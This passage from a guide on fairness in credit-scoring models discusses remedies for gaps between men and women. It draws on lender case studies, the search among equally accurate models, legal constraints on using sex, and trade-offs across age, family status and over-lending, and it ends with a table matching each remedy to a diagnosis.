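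The South African figures come from a simulation. The bank's actual model leaves out sex, partly because of the country's credit law. AB Bank Zambia, which the guide also describes, included sex in its scorecard, where it accounted for about 5% of the maximum score. Women received 57% of the bank's micro loans in 2012–2019 and 60% of the more than 16,500 it made with the scorecard in 2020–2023. The share of bad loans fell from 5% for women and 7% for men to 3.5% for both.

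This evidence comes from actual lending, but the bank did not run a blind scorecard alongside the new one, and the mix of applicants may have changed. Bad loans fell partly because the bank sent riskier applicants through a longer manual check, so the 3.5% covers a safer group than before.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Many models can predict default almost equally well while accepting different people. Researchers call this group of models the Rashomon set. A lender can train a large number of models with different features and settings, keep those within a chosen distance of the best one's accuracy, and use the one with the smallest gap between men and women. The lender needs applicants' sex only to measure the gaps. Hurlin and colleagues found that small changes in a decision tree's settings could decide whether it passed a fairness test, so there are often models with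 different gaps to choose from.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes that a deliberate search is well worth the effort, but *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) warns that the promised benefits may not appear in practice. Chance is one likely reason. If 1,000 models all had a true gap of 5 points, and their measured gaps varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the smallest measured gap would be about 3.4 points. A lender should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on applicants it did not use in the search.

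A few of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study train thousands of candidate models and accept a 1–2% loss of performance, while others accept no loss. One participant described modellers who treated a change of a millionth in the AUC as meaningful, but another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. That is a good argument against refusing to give up any performance for fairness. Alcarva's loss of 1.1 AUC points is about 1.5% of the AUC, within the 1–2% that a few lenders accept.

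How a lender organises the work also matters. Many American lenders keep protected data, and sometimes even the test results, away from the people who build the model. One engineer described teams being told to change a model without learning what was wrong. Another firm gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because enough uses would indirectly reveal the protected data.

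### The legal risk in the remedy

Separate cut-offs or models would generally be direct discrimination in Britain, the EU and the United States, even if they helped women overall. Caire and Fernandez Vidal say most developing countries have no such ban, so these remedies are mainly available there.

Averaging, reweighting and adversarial training use sex only to build the model, so two applicants with the same data always get the same score. These methods are therefore much easier to defend, but many American lenders believe that protected data should play no part in building a model. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law and say it leads lenders to choose weaker methods. Searching among models has met less resistance. The legal department at one engineer's firm approved it because the firm used the protected data only to compare finished models.

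American lenders also have less reason to look for a remedy now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B. The new rule also covers proxies that a lender adopts to favour a group, so a lender that changes gambling's weight to correct an error, and not to approve more women, should record that reason. For-profit lenders can no longer use sex as a criterion in special purpose credit programmes.

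### Groups that the remedy overlooks

Correcting a model for one attribute can make it less fair for another. Chhun and colleagues give the example of a correction for gender that increases unfairness by age. A participant in Black and colleagues' study called this conflict a "train-crash" problem for lenders who try to narrow the gaps for every protected group at once.

Family status needs its own check for the same reason. In the Spanish data, having one or two children counted in favour of married borrowers and against single ones, and a correction for sex might not change that. Averaging out sex also would not fix the car loan model that overstated how much divorce raised a woman's risk, because men and women would still get the same penalty for divorce. Only a model that used sex at the time of the decision could give them different penalties.

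A lender should therefore compare acceptance rates by sex, age, marital status and number of children before and after any change. More comparisons make false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and the usual 5% significance level, Chhun and colleagues note, a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant gap. They recommend also reporting the smallest gap the sample could have detected.

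### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

More approvals do not always help the group that receives them. Chhun and colleagues note that a refusal can deprive a reliable borrower of an opportunity, while an approval can push someone who can't repay into excessive debt. They add that EU banking rules tend to protect customers by having lenders refuse risky loans, while the AI Act focuses more on exclusion.

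The earlier example of lender B shows the danger of aiming for equal acceptance rates. Only 15 of the 50 men it refused would have repaid. If it approved 14 of those men at random to match the women's acceptance rate, about 10 would default. A good model would choose better than chance, but some of the extra loans would still go to men who could not repay.

The simulation with TymeBank's loans has a milder version of the same problem. Separate cut-offs would approve 67 more women per 1,000 borrowers. About seven of them would fail to repay on time, and the other 60 would gain a loan they could afford. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the loans and on what happens to people who fall behind, which acceptance rates don't measure.

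Averaging out sex raises this concern less because it doesn't target a particular acceptance rate. It can still increase lending to gamblers by lowering their risk scores. A separate affordability check for every applicant would limit the harm.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| What the tests found | Remedy | When the lender needs sex | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features reveal sex, but no weight shifts and acceptance rates are similar | No change; repeat the tests after each retraining | Testing | Cost of the tests |
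| A few payments carry most of the signal and add little to predicting default | Delete them and recalculate the totals | Testing | Usually little accuracy |
| A feature's weight shifts when the tester adds sex | Average out sex | Training | Slightly less accuracy; some gap remains |
| One feature drives the gap in a model that the lender can't retrain | Give everyone the same value for it | Testing | That feature's information about default |
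| A gap exists, and equally accurate models have smaller ones | Search for the model with the smallest gap | Choosing the model | Computing time and fresh test data |
| Past disadvantage distorts one group's record of default | Reweight past loans or penalise scores that reveal sex | Training | 1.1 AUC points for reweighting in Alcarva's study; possibly more defaults |
| The same feature predicts default differently for women and men | Separate models, where the law allows them | Training and decision | Loans lost by the other sex; direct discrimination in Britain, the EU and the United States |
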